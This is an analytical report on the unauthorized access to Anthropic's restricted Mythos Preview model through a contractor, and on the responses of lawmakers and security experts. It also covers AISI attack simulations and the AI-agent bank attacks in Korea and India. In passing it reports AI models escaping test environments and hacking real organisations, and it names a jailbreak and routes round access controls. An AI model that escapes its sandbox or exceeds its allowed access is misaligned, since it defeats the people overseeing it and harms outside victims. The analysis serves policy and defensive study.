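- whether it had taken part in Anthropic's talks with US agencies, and if not, why not;
- when it expected adversaries to have comparable hacking tools, and how it was preparing;
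- whether it had assessed what the label cost national security.

None of the questions is about how well Anthropic guarded the model, and the press release does not mention the breach. The ban was also less complete than Whitesides and Houlahan assumed. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, had the model, and by mid-May the department was saying that it used Mythos to look for vulnerabilities despite the label, CyberScoop reported. Houlahan did touch on oversight, saying that the administration's quarrel with Anthropic had weakened efforts to hold AI companies accountable for safety.

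In the Senate, Democratic leader Chuck Schumer was worried about state and local governments. A 7 May letter to the homeland security secretary, published by Senate Democrats (2026), starts from the announcement of Mythos Preview and criticises the lack of an effective plan for coordinating with those governments.

### Warner's case against relying on goodwill

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, moved further towards compulsory oversight than most of these legislators, though it took him a few months. On 7 April he applauded the companies in Project Glasswing and hoped that the industry would speed up its patching (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Statement on Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 2 June he welcomed President Trump's executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models before release. He said that his committee had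 backed the same idea, with the NSA in charge, in each of the last three years. But he warned that the administration could exploit the tests to press companies into changing their products for political ends (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order*, 2026).

Nine days later, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and that this took only hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Neither Rudd nor the NSA has publicly confirmed it, but social media posts presented Warner's remark as an official confirmation by the NSA.

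Later that month, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more cautious account, which KIRO 7 ran as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

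The two accounts differ over whether the model exploited the flaws, as "broke into" suggests, or only found them. The official did not say how many systems were affected or whether the model later exploited any of the flaws. Since one account is second-hand and the other anonymous, the safest conclusion is that the model quickly found weaknesses in some highly sensitive systems. The agencies had agreed to the exercise, which was unconnected with the breach. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* described it as an authorised drill on government networks.

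Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, a post on a personal blog, gives a longer version of Warner's remark, in which he says "thank God it was Anthropic" and warns against relying on "a less ethical CEO" and on "plain voluntary testing alone". If the blog quotes him correctly, he was citing the test to argue for stricter rules, not to criticize the company. Anthropic largely agreed with him. Quartz (2026) reported that the company had asked Congress the day before to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and to let the government block dangerous releases.

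On 23 July Warner said that it was not enough to rely on "the goodwill of some of these tech CEOs". *Warner unveils AI legislative package targeting data centers, worker displacement* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he was talking about OpenAI. During an internal test, one of OpenAI's models had broken out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 21 July, Warner had introduced a bill to make testing before release compulsory (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan*). He compared such testing to the safety standards for drugs and cars.

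His argument is strong when the danger comes from a company's choices. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to the public in April, and a rival with fewer scruples or less money might sell a similar model. A compulsory test would give the government a chance to find out what such a model can do before customers get it.

Warner's proposal would have done little about the breach. Anthropic had already briefed US officials on the model's abilities, and a test of those abilities would not have covered a contractor's permissions. To prevent a repeat, Congress would have to regulate how AI companies and their contractors guard a model the companies have decided to restrict. The House members' line about vendor environments is closer to this than Warner's proposal is, but what they proposed was voluntary. Warner does not appear to have cited the breach in any of these statements.

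### Objections to the order of June

The export order of 12 June was a kind of federal intervention that few legislators had asked for. Thompson, who had missed the demonstration in May, said that AI rules should rest on "standards and procedures" so that the public could trust that decisions followed the evidence. The administration had instead left the rules to political appointees, and companies had to guess how to comply. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chairman, supported treating such models as a national security matter but did not want the response to hurt American companies or the people defending critical networks. Angus King, a Maine independent, was "a little skeptical" because of the administration's known hostility to Anthropic, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026).

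On 18 June House members from both parties demanded that the administration explain its restrictions on Anthropic and say whether other AI companies should expect the same treatment (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*). In August five Democratic senators, including Warner, wrote in a letter that the government "cannot be passive" after the OpenAI incident, but that its recent decisions about access to advanced models raised serious concerns about process and transparency (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

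Thompson objects to arbitrary decisions, which is a better argument for a law with published criteria than for leaving the companies alone. The objection also exposes a weakness in Magaziner's position, at least as AllMind AI summarises it, because a "federal framework" could mean anything from fixed security standards to a broad power for officials to switch models off.

### Letters to Anthropic

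At least one member of Congress had asked Anthropic about its security before the company announced Mythos Preview. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Dario Amodei on 2 April after Anthropic accidentally published internal source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, the second such leak in little more than a year. He warned that the United States would lose a national security advantage if somebody replicated Claude, and he asked why the company had relaxed some of its internal safety rules. Gottheimer already feared that attackers would use the coming Mythos model, and he wanted to know how exposed Anthropic was to further outside attacks, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026). Anthropic blamed the leak on human error in preparing a release and said it was not a security breach. If Bloomberg's source is right, outsiders were using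 Mythos Preview five days after Gottheimer sent his letter.

Gottheimer wrote to Amodei again in the spring with almost the opposite complaint. Organisations in Project Glasswing had signed non-disclosure agreements that, as he understood them, prevented the organisations from telling others about the flaws they found. A large hospital with access to Mythos Preview could not warn a smaller one that ran similar software. Gottheimer asked Anthropic to drop that part of the agreement, and the company added exceptions for urgent threats, according to his office's press release, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (18 May 2026). The change required no legislation, and small banks stood to gain from it because many of them depended on warnings from larger ones. Neither his letter nor the press release mentions the breach, which had been public for almost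 four weeks when the release came out.

Several searches found no letter from any legislator to Anthropic about the breach. One may still exist, since members of Congress do not publish all their letters, and they could also have questioned the company in the closed briefings. But they usually publicise a demand for answers from a well-known company, so a formal public inquiry would probably have left some trace.

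Members of Congress were much less restrained in August. On 10 August, Greg Casar of Texas and 21 other House Democrats sent Amodei 17 questions about three incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked real organisations during security tests. The earliest incident happened in April 2026, the same month as the breach, but was separate from it. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for Anthropic, ran the test environment. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected to the internet, although the models had been told that it was not. In their letter, released by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), the members called for hearings, a full investigation and federal guardrails, and asked Anthropic to publish its logs. MLex's *AI CEOs should testify before Congress about security risks, House Democrats say* (2026) reported that 19 House Democrats asked the Speaker on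 the same day to have the heads of the largest AI companies testify.

These incidents drew a sharper response than the breach for good reason. Three organisations had been hacked, whereas nobody has identified a victim of the April group. Anthropic had also described the test incidents itself, so the members could ask about established facts instead of one unnamed person's account. OpenAI had disclosed its own incident just nine days before Anthropic's disclosure.

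Anthropic replied on 24 August, the members' deadline. In a follow-up on 2 September, Casar called the answer "insufficient" (Casar, 2026). The company had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. It had not said, for instance, how often its models had acted outside their set limits in the past year. Casar noted that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic did not begin reviewing its tests until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic had agreed to an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Casar asked the company to publish the findings in full. He wanted complete answers by 15 September.

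In August, the members asked whether Anthropic had verified the integrity of its partner's environment and why the partner's monitoring had not caught the problem. Both questions would have suited the April breach, when Anthropic's control over its technology had also failed in a system that another company was involved in running or using. But the members asked only about the evaluation partner, so Anthropic could have answered all 17 questions in full without mentioning the contractor through which outsiders had reached Mythos Preview.

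## What security commentators thought the breach proved

Security specialists paid more attention than Congress to how the outsiders had gained access to Mythos Preview. Within days of Bloomberg's story, they had drawn nearly opposite conclusions. Some thought that if hobbyists could use the model, hostile governments probably could too. Others saw a common mistake with a contractor's permissions, and sceptics were already saying that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's danger.

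### How the group found the model

The group's members belonged to a Discord channel for finding information about unreleased AI models. SiliconANGLE reported that one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and so had permission to use some of the company's systems. The group still had to find the new model. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it guessed the model's location using clues about Anthropic's past practices, which were in data hackers had earlier stolen from Mercor, a start-up involved in training AI.

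Kyars (2026), in *Mythos*, a post on a personal blog, pieces together the press reports. The group apparently used bots to collect clues from public sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code. It combined them with what the Mercor data revealed about how Anthropic named its models, and guessed the address. The vendor environment then accepted the contractor's existing permissions, even though the contractor may never have needed access to the model. Kyars compares this to having a key that opens a whole building and a map showing that the rooms have predictable names. A well-designed system would have refused access even to someone who guessed the right address.

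Kyars had no inside information. The last step is an inference, since nobody has published the address or the permission settings. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security described something similar to eSecurity Planet, in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*. He said the users had got in "reportedly by just changing a model name", so he was relying on reports too.

### The alarmed commentators

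David Lindner of Contrast Security thought a leak was bound to happen. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if "some random Discord online forum" had got access, then "it's already been breached by China". In *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (Daring Fireball, 2026), the technology blogger John Gruber asked why anyone should assume that the intelligence agencies of Russia, North Korea and Iran did not have access as well.

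Information Security Buzz, a trade website, collected comments from seven security company executives on 23 April. John Gallagher of Viakoo said that not knowing who had the model was like "uncontrolled distribution of enriched uranium". He expected attackers to avoid the 50 or so organisations using it for defence and target others, especially those running industrial equipment and internet-connected devices on unusual operating systems.

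Nicole Carignan of Darktrace worried most that intruders might learn of serious flaws that nobody had patched. Raluca Saceanu, another security executive, also saw the breach as a case of dangerous capabilities spreading. But Carignan added that attackers "do not need this system", only one that is good enough, and that combining several weaker models and tools might be sufficient. On that view, the breach was an early sign of a spread that would have happened anyway.

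In *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, a commentary for Fortune, Stefanie Schappert (2026), a journalist at the security news site Cybernews, argued that AI could now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders had hours instead of days to patch them. She asked readers to imagine the damage if the next people through "that door" were criminals. Her article wrongly dated the model's debut to February. Most of her argument did not depend on the breach. It relied on a briefing about defenders who already had more flaws than they could sort and fix, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published within days of the model's announcement.

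### Walden on infrastructure

Kemba Walden, a former acting US national cyber director, published a commentary in Fortune on 23 April. *Former national cyber director* (Walden, 2026) does not mention the breach, though it is easy to mistake for a response to it. Walden asks whether people should fear the model "in the hands of America's adversaries", but treats this as a future possibility. The only incident she describes is the model's escape from a restricted test environment, which Anthropic itself had reported.

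Walden's subject is technical debt, the repairs and replacements that an organisation has put off. Large companies can usually afford to catch up, but much of the American water and power supply depends on small firms and state and local agencies that can't. She wanted public and private investment directed to them. If she is right, a warning to patch faster does little to help a water company with old equipment and hardly any technical staff.

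*Mythos And AI Hacking* (Vickers, 2026) cites a British government review which found that 28% of the systems in central government departments were outdated in 2024. The share ranged from 10% to 50% in hospital trusts and from 10% to 70% in police forces. Vickers also cites a 2025 report which found that even companies with more than 1,000 employees failed to repair 45% of the vulnerabilities they found over a year. These figures support Walden's worry about slow repairs, whether or not any outsider used Mythos Preview.

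### The commentators who were less impressed

Kyars called the incident "mostly a permissions bug with better branding". WIRED, in *Discord Sleuths Gained Unauthorized Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, described the group as "amateur sleuths" who had needed no AI hacking. IANS (2026), which advises companies on security, also stressed in *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* that the techniques were ordinary, and concluded that companies should look harder at their AI vendors.

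Several executives quoted in Information Security Buzz agreed about the cause. Diana Kelley of Noma Security blamed a failure at the boundary between two trusted environments, a familiar problem when outside firms have special privileges. Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio said the group had needed only a contractor, a pattern in web addresses and a guess to get in.

They agreed less about the remedy. Varadarajan recommended decoys that expose intruders, Agnidipta Sarkar of ColorTokens recommended dividing networks into small sealed-off segments, and Heath Renfrow of Fenix24 stressed the ability to recover. Each man's advice roughly matched what his own company sells. Sarkar also credited Anthropic with detecting the breach, but nothing on the public record supports that claim.

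### Altman's charge of "fear-based marketing"

Sam Altman criticised how Anthropic had promoted the model, not the breach. He told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that Anthropic was in effect announcing a bomb and then adding, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (Shopifreaks, 2026). He also suggested that some people in the industry used safety as a reason to keep AI in few hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards wider release.

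Altman runs OpenAI, a direct competitor, and stood to gain if customers thought Anthropic was exaggerating. OpenAI had also expanded its own restricted programme for cyber defenders a week earlier, so it evidently thought some users needed vetting. The comparison is also unfair on one point, since Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in free use before it charged them. TechRadar recalled in *Australia joins countries trialing Claude Mythos* that OpenAI had apparently issued similar warnings about one of its own early models, which turned out to be less powerful than it had suggested.

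The charge could still be true, since a company can believe its own warnings and also profit from them. Vickers wrote that most informed observers saw the decision to withhold the model as partly marketing and partly responsibility. Even Lindner, who warned that China had the model, was unsure how much of the danger was hype.

Other sceptics had technical reasons, several of which Newport collects in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. The head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available AI models, reported that small, cheap ones had reproduced much of the analysis when given the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Stanislav Fort, an AI security researcher, tested eight existing models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight found it.

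These tests are good evidence that other models could also recognise such flaws, but weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was nothing special, because recognising a known flaw is much easier than finding an unknown one in millions of lines of code. As Newport describes them, neither test measured the ability to build working exploits, which had worried Anthropic most.

### From an online forum to China

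Lindner's inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A group of amateurs got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.
2. Chinese state hackers are more skilled than amateurs and want the model more.
3. Therefore they have got in too.

One of the amateurs demonstrated the model to Bloomberg, which is good evidence that the group got in, though the date rests on that person's word. The argument depends on getting in having been easy, but the contractor's permissions and the stolen clues gave the group an unusual advantage. Its success mostly shows that it had an opportunity, and is little evidence of how long a skilled attacker without that advantage would need.

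A state intelligence service can create its own opportunities by bribing a contractor's employee, stealing the employee's password or getting an agent hired. Gallagher thought somebody might well turn an authorised user at a Glasswing partner. So although the insider's involvement weakens Lindner's argument, it doesn't refute it.

The evidence for skill and motive is strong. Joyce Hakmeh of the think tank Chatham House pointed out to Vickers that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, has targeted American power grids and pipelines. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies explain in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*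 (2026) that the companies got around geographic restrictions through intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when they were blocked. The models they reached included versions of Claude.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* also describes a state espionage operator that used the company's models in a campaign against several victims. But a product that Anthropic sells to the public is much easier to get than one it has given to about 50 organisations. The Chinese companies had to hide where they were, and to use Mythos Preview they would also have needed an account with access to it.

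Skill and motive make an intrusion more likely, but Lindner spoke as if they made it certain. Some invented numbers illustrate how much the breach should change an observer's estimate. Suppose the observer thinks Anthropic's controls are equally likely to be loose or tight, and that a state service would get past loose controls 80% of the time and tight ones 20% of the time. The chance that the state service has the model is then 50%. Suppose also that hobbyists would get past loose controls 40% of the time and tight ones 5% of the time. Learning that hobbyists succeeded raises the chance that the controls are loose from 50% to 89%, and the chance that the state service has the model from 50% to about 73%.

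Now suppose that with an insider's help the hobbyists had a 20% chance even against tight controls. Their success is then weaker evidence that the controls are loose. The probability of loose controls is 67%, and the chance that the state service has gained access rises only to 60%. In both cases the breach is a reason to worry more about China, but it is far from conclusive evidence that the service has access.

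Later events have not settled it either. On 13 June, the day after the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials had acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The claim came from one unnamed person, and it was unclear which group was involved, how it had got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the restrictions.

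It is also unclear which model the suspicion concerned. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public the same week, and Amazon had found a way to jailbreak it. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) says the suspicion was that the Chinese group had already used this jailbreak. If so, the group misused a publicly available model in June, and the report does not confirm what Lindner said about a restricted model in April.

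Two later reports are weak evidence against Lindner's conclusion. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chinese officials were privately worried about a model they could not get and feared the United States might turn it into a weapon. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September the head of China's Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos as a sign of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not allege that anyone had used it against China. The evidence is weak because an intelligence service that had the model would be unlikely to tell other officials, let alone announce it in a journal, and a country can fear a weapon that it also possesses. Lindner's conclusion remains plausible, but nobody has publicly shown that it is true.

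### What the group's harmless use shows

If the group used the model only for harmless tasks, that is mildly reassuring about this group, but the next one could behave differently. Hobbyists who look for unreleased models want to try them out, but a ransomware gang that wanted exploits could use the same gap in a contractor's permissions. Renfrow called the group's good intentions "irrelevant" because Anthropic had lost control either way.

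We also learn very little about the model's abilities from harmless use, because asking for a web page doesn't test how well it can break into computers. A failed attack on a bank would have given the sceptics some evidence, though it might have failed because of the group rather than the model.

Gallagher had a different reason for calm. He thought a serious leak would have prompted a quick public warning, so the lack of one suggested that little had got out. But he said this two days after Bloomberg's story, while Anthropic was still investigating. The company has been silent since then, which could mean the incident was either trivial or embarrassing.

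### Anthropic's security and the model's danger

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how well Anthropic guards its models with whether Mythos Preview is as dangerous as the company said. The breach is evidence about Anthropic's security, since it shows that a contractor's permissions reached too far and that the company apparently failed to stop the outsiders for two weeks. Judging the model's danger requires testing it or looking at what attackers do with similar tools.

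Gruber treated the danger of the model and the seriousness of the breach as a single question. He wrote that if the model is as dangerous as Anthropic says, the breach was "a colossal screw up", and if the breach was no big deal, the company had been exaggerating. He left out a third possibility that fits the public record at least as well, which is that the model may be dangerous but the breach did little harm because the people who got in did not want to do any.

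In *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, Tom's Hardware wrote that the breach raised questions about how well Anthropic protects its customers' data and how good Mythos is at preventing breaches. These are separate questions, because a model that finds mistakes in code doesn't control which accounts a contractor may use. The same article concedes that AI tools can do little against this kind of intrusion.

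The people who played down the breach made different arguments. Altman's charge was only about the model's danger, so even if he were completely right, Anthropic would still have failed to control who used a product it had promised to restrict. Kyars took the model's abilities seriously and argued only about security. He thought AI companies were in effect becoming "access-control companies" that had to track contractors, test accounts and web addresses as carefully as they guarded their models' weights.

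Kelley was right that "the stakes here scale with the asset". The same loose permission is much more serious if it opens a program that writes exploits than if it opens one that drafts emails. A company that warns the public about a model's power therefore sets itself a higher standard for guarding it.

Warnings about a model can also make it harder to guard. Tim Mackey of the software security company Black Duck thought that Anthropic's message had worked as a challenge, like a capture-the-flag contest in which hackers compete to break into a system. Hobbyists who collect unreleased models would want this one more because Anthropic had called it too dangerous to release, whether or not that was true.

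## Whether the feared AI-enabled attacks followed

From late September 2026, attackers used AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human help) to break into banks in South Korea and trigger fraudulent payments in India. No public report links these attacks to Mythos Preview or the breach, and none of the attacks disrupted a financial system in the way some officials had feared.

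### The forecasts and how to test them

In March 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials that Mythos, which it had not yet announced, made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". An unnamed source who had attended a briefing on the coming models said a large-scale attack "could hit this year".

Neither statement is easy to prove wrong. A year without such attacks would not disprove a claim that they "could" happen, and a single year can hardly test a claim that they are "much more likely". "Large-scale" might mean many victims or a great deal of damage. If only the number of victims counted, the standard would be easy to meet, because a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used AI agents against about 30 targets, as Anthropic disclosed in late 2025. The AI did 80–90% of the tactical work in that case, according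 to Axios.

A fair test is whether, before the end of 2026, attackers who relied on AI for most of the work either broke into many organisations in one campaign or caused serious disruption beyond their direct victims. To confirm Anthropic's version, an investigator would also have to show that the attackers' success depended on a model roughly as capable as Mythos Preview.

The company's other forecast, which Senator Warren cited in June, was that other organisations would introduce comparable models within 18 months. Counted from 7 April, that period ends in October 2027. A rival model that matched Mythos Preview on the same tests would fulfil the forecast, even if its developer restricted access as Anthropic did. Banks therefore have more reason to worry about attackers gaining unrestricted access to such a model.

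### The simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview with two kinds of exercise. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack requires many steps across several machines.

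AISI therefore also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. At Anthropic's list prices for Mythos Preview, that would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discount. The model was still improving as it approached the limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

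In May, AISI published results for a later saved version of the same model. This version also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that the earlier version had got stuck on.

| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
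| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

According to Epoch AI, Project Glasswing participants received the newer version. The widely quoted result of three in ten therefore probably understates what they could do with the model, and perhaps what the April intruders could have done. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the gap between three and six could be partly luck.

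OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the earlier checkpoint on this test within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. Epoch AI still judged the newer Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits, so the 18-month forecast had not quite come true by June. Because OpenAI has released several stronger models since then, a rival has very likely caught up by now, well before October 2027.

### Why a bank is harder to attack

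AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack, whereas an outsider trying to rob a bank would first have to get into its network. AISI had also arranged the weaknesses in a sequence, so there was always a route to full control. In a real bank, an intruder might get past the first few machines and find no way further.

The bigger difference is that the simulated network had no security staff and none of the usual defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. At a bank, an alert may lead staff to lock a stolen account or disconnect a machine, which ends the attack or forces the intruder to start again. Even if staff had only a 5% chance of stopping the intruder at each of 32 steps, they would stop about four in five attacks.

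AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to their network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. By May the institute was building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

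The simulation may understate attackers' strength in one respect. A criminal with an automated tool can try hundreds of firms, so a low success rate at each one is no great obstacle. Some real financial firms are also so poorly defended that they resemble AISI's undefended network, as inspectors in South Korea found in October.

### Whether the model was better at finding flaws

The best-known figure on finding flaws comes from Firefox. On the day Bloomberg reported the breach, Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. A previous search with Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22.

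That is a twelvefold increase, but not a controlled comparison. Mozilla's developers had been working on such searches around the clock since February, so they had more practice by the second search and may have spent more on it. PC Gamer's *Defenders finally have a chance to win decisively* reported that Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said an elite human researcher could have found every one of the flaws. But such researchers are too scarce for any software maker to hire enough of them to examine all its code.

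The quality of the reports had also improved. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), AI-generated reports to open-source projects had mostly been plausible but wrong a few months earlier, and they took seconds to produce but much longer to disprove.

In a June review, Epoch AI tried to separate the model's abilities from the publicity and money around it. To measure exploit ability, it combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the previous pace, the best models would have reached its level around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

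The researchers had no good test of how well models find flaws, because models already scored close to the maximum on the existing ones. They instead counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It is unclear how much of this rise was due to Mythos Preview's abilities, because spending on such searches also rose sharply in those months, including Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in free use. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if people had spent as much on running them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy research group IAPS, also notes that models already had sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025.

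Mythos Preview found just one minor vulnerability in curl, an open-source program that transfers data over the internet, and raised four false alarms. Curl's developers had already searched the code heavily with other AI tools, and the lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than those tools. But curl is unusually well inspected, so this result is a poor guide to decades-old banking software that nobody has checked in the same way.

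Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear, but probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity. It did not regard the model's abilities as mere hype. The model's skill at exploiting flaws supports Anthropic's original worry better than the large number of flaws found.

### The South Korean bank attacks

It came to light on 30 September that South Korean officials believed AI agents had helped to hack several banks. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, called it the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector.

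Regulators initially counted seven affected firms. By 14 October the count was 16, including four commercial banks, four savings banks and two cryptocurrency businesses (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The attacks exposed about 100,000 personal records, some with national identity numbers. Regulators had found no sign that the attackers took account or card numbers.

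Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, far more than the other large banks. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89. The attackers could see the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of the affected Shinhan customers.

The American security company CrowdStrike traced the campaign in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). It concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese-developed tool that automates penetration testing. ARTEX connects to a language model and can then scan for weaknesses and work out a path of attack. Its developer warns on the tool's page against using it on live websites.

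*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) says that ARTEX ran mainly on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash in these attacks. The attacker also used the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, says that the attacker used Claude itself and asked it where criminals sell stolen Korean data. The two accounts leave some doubt about how much any Anthropic model contributed, but neither mentions Mythos.

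CrowdStrike knew these details because it had found the attacker's coding sessions. In one session, the attacker asked for help with a CV, giving their age as 26 and their location as southern China. They had first entered a birth date that would make them 19, so the details may be false. Police had not established whether the attacker was one person or a group.

The weaknesses were mostly familiar. Pape (2026) wrote in *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites* that the attackers entered through peripheral systems and that the apparent failures were in "ordinary cyber hygiene". Regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130, or 23%. Common ones were missing patches, poor oversight of systems that manufacturers no longer support, and no security monitoring at night. A senior official complained that firms were "still failing to meet basic security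 requirements" despite repeated warnings. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission, the main financial regulator, admitted that the government's response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

Customers may have reacted as well. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits, which people can withdraw at any time, fell 3% at the five largest lenders in the 11 days after 30 September, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion. This is far from a bank run, and such balances also move for ordinary reasons. Still, the drop is the closest thing in these months to what the IMF and others feared, that a cyberattack would weaken confidence in banks the attacker had not attacked.

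### Fraudulent payments in India

The Indian attackers took money as well as data. CERT-In, the government's cyber agency, warned about their campaign on 9 October and updated the warning in early November. Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) lists digital lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges among the targets. A second government agency said the attackers got in through unpatched software or badly configured servers, then used the firms' payment systems to send out tens of millions of rupees (hundreds of thousands of dollars) or more. The agencies have not published a total.

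CERT-In found that AI agents had cut the time between the first break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours, The Hacker News reported in *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). A bank that reviews alerts each morning could lose money overnight. The attackers also preferred to strike on weekends and holidays.

Another CERT-In advisory, issued in mid-November, described attackers who changed business records or approval rules and then let the victim's own systems make the payments. The payments raised no alarm because each one followed the normal procedure. To stop this kind of fraud, a firm has to patch its systems and also check changes to its records independently, for instance by phoning a supplier whose bank details have changed.

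CERT-In also found agents analysing patches to produce exploits for known vulnerabilities, which Carlini and colleagues had warned about in April. This finding covered several sectors, not only finance.

*CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that attackers were still breaking into firms, including some that had taken corrective measures after the earlier warnings. In several cases, they returned to firms that had not completely fixed their weaknesses.

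ARTEX was also among the tools used in the Indian campaign, but anyone can download it, so the overlap is weak evidence that the same people were responsible. Chinese spies have apparently adopted it too. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that used it with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets.

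### How far the forecasts came true

In October 2026, AI-assisted attackers hit 16 financial firms in one country within a few weeks. This arguably fulfilled the forecast of a large attack that year in number of victims, but not in damage. No publicly known AI-assisted attack since April 2026 comes close to the MOVEit thefts, which had more than two thousand victims.

Anthropic's more specific warning, that Mythos would make such attacks more likely, has no clear support so far. The attackers in South Korea and India used publicly available tools, and the models CrowdStrike identified were not restricted. This fits Carignan's statement in April that attackers needed only a system that was good enough. Tighter control of Mythos Preview would therefore probably not have protected the Korean banks.

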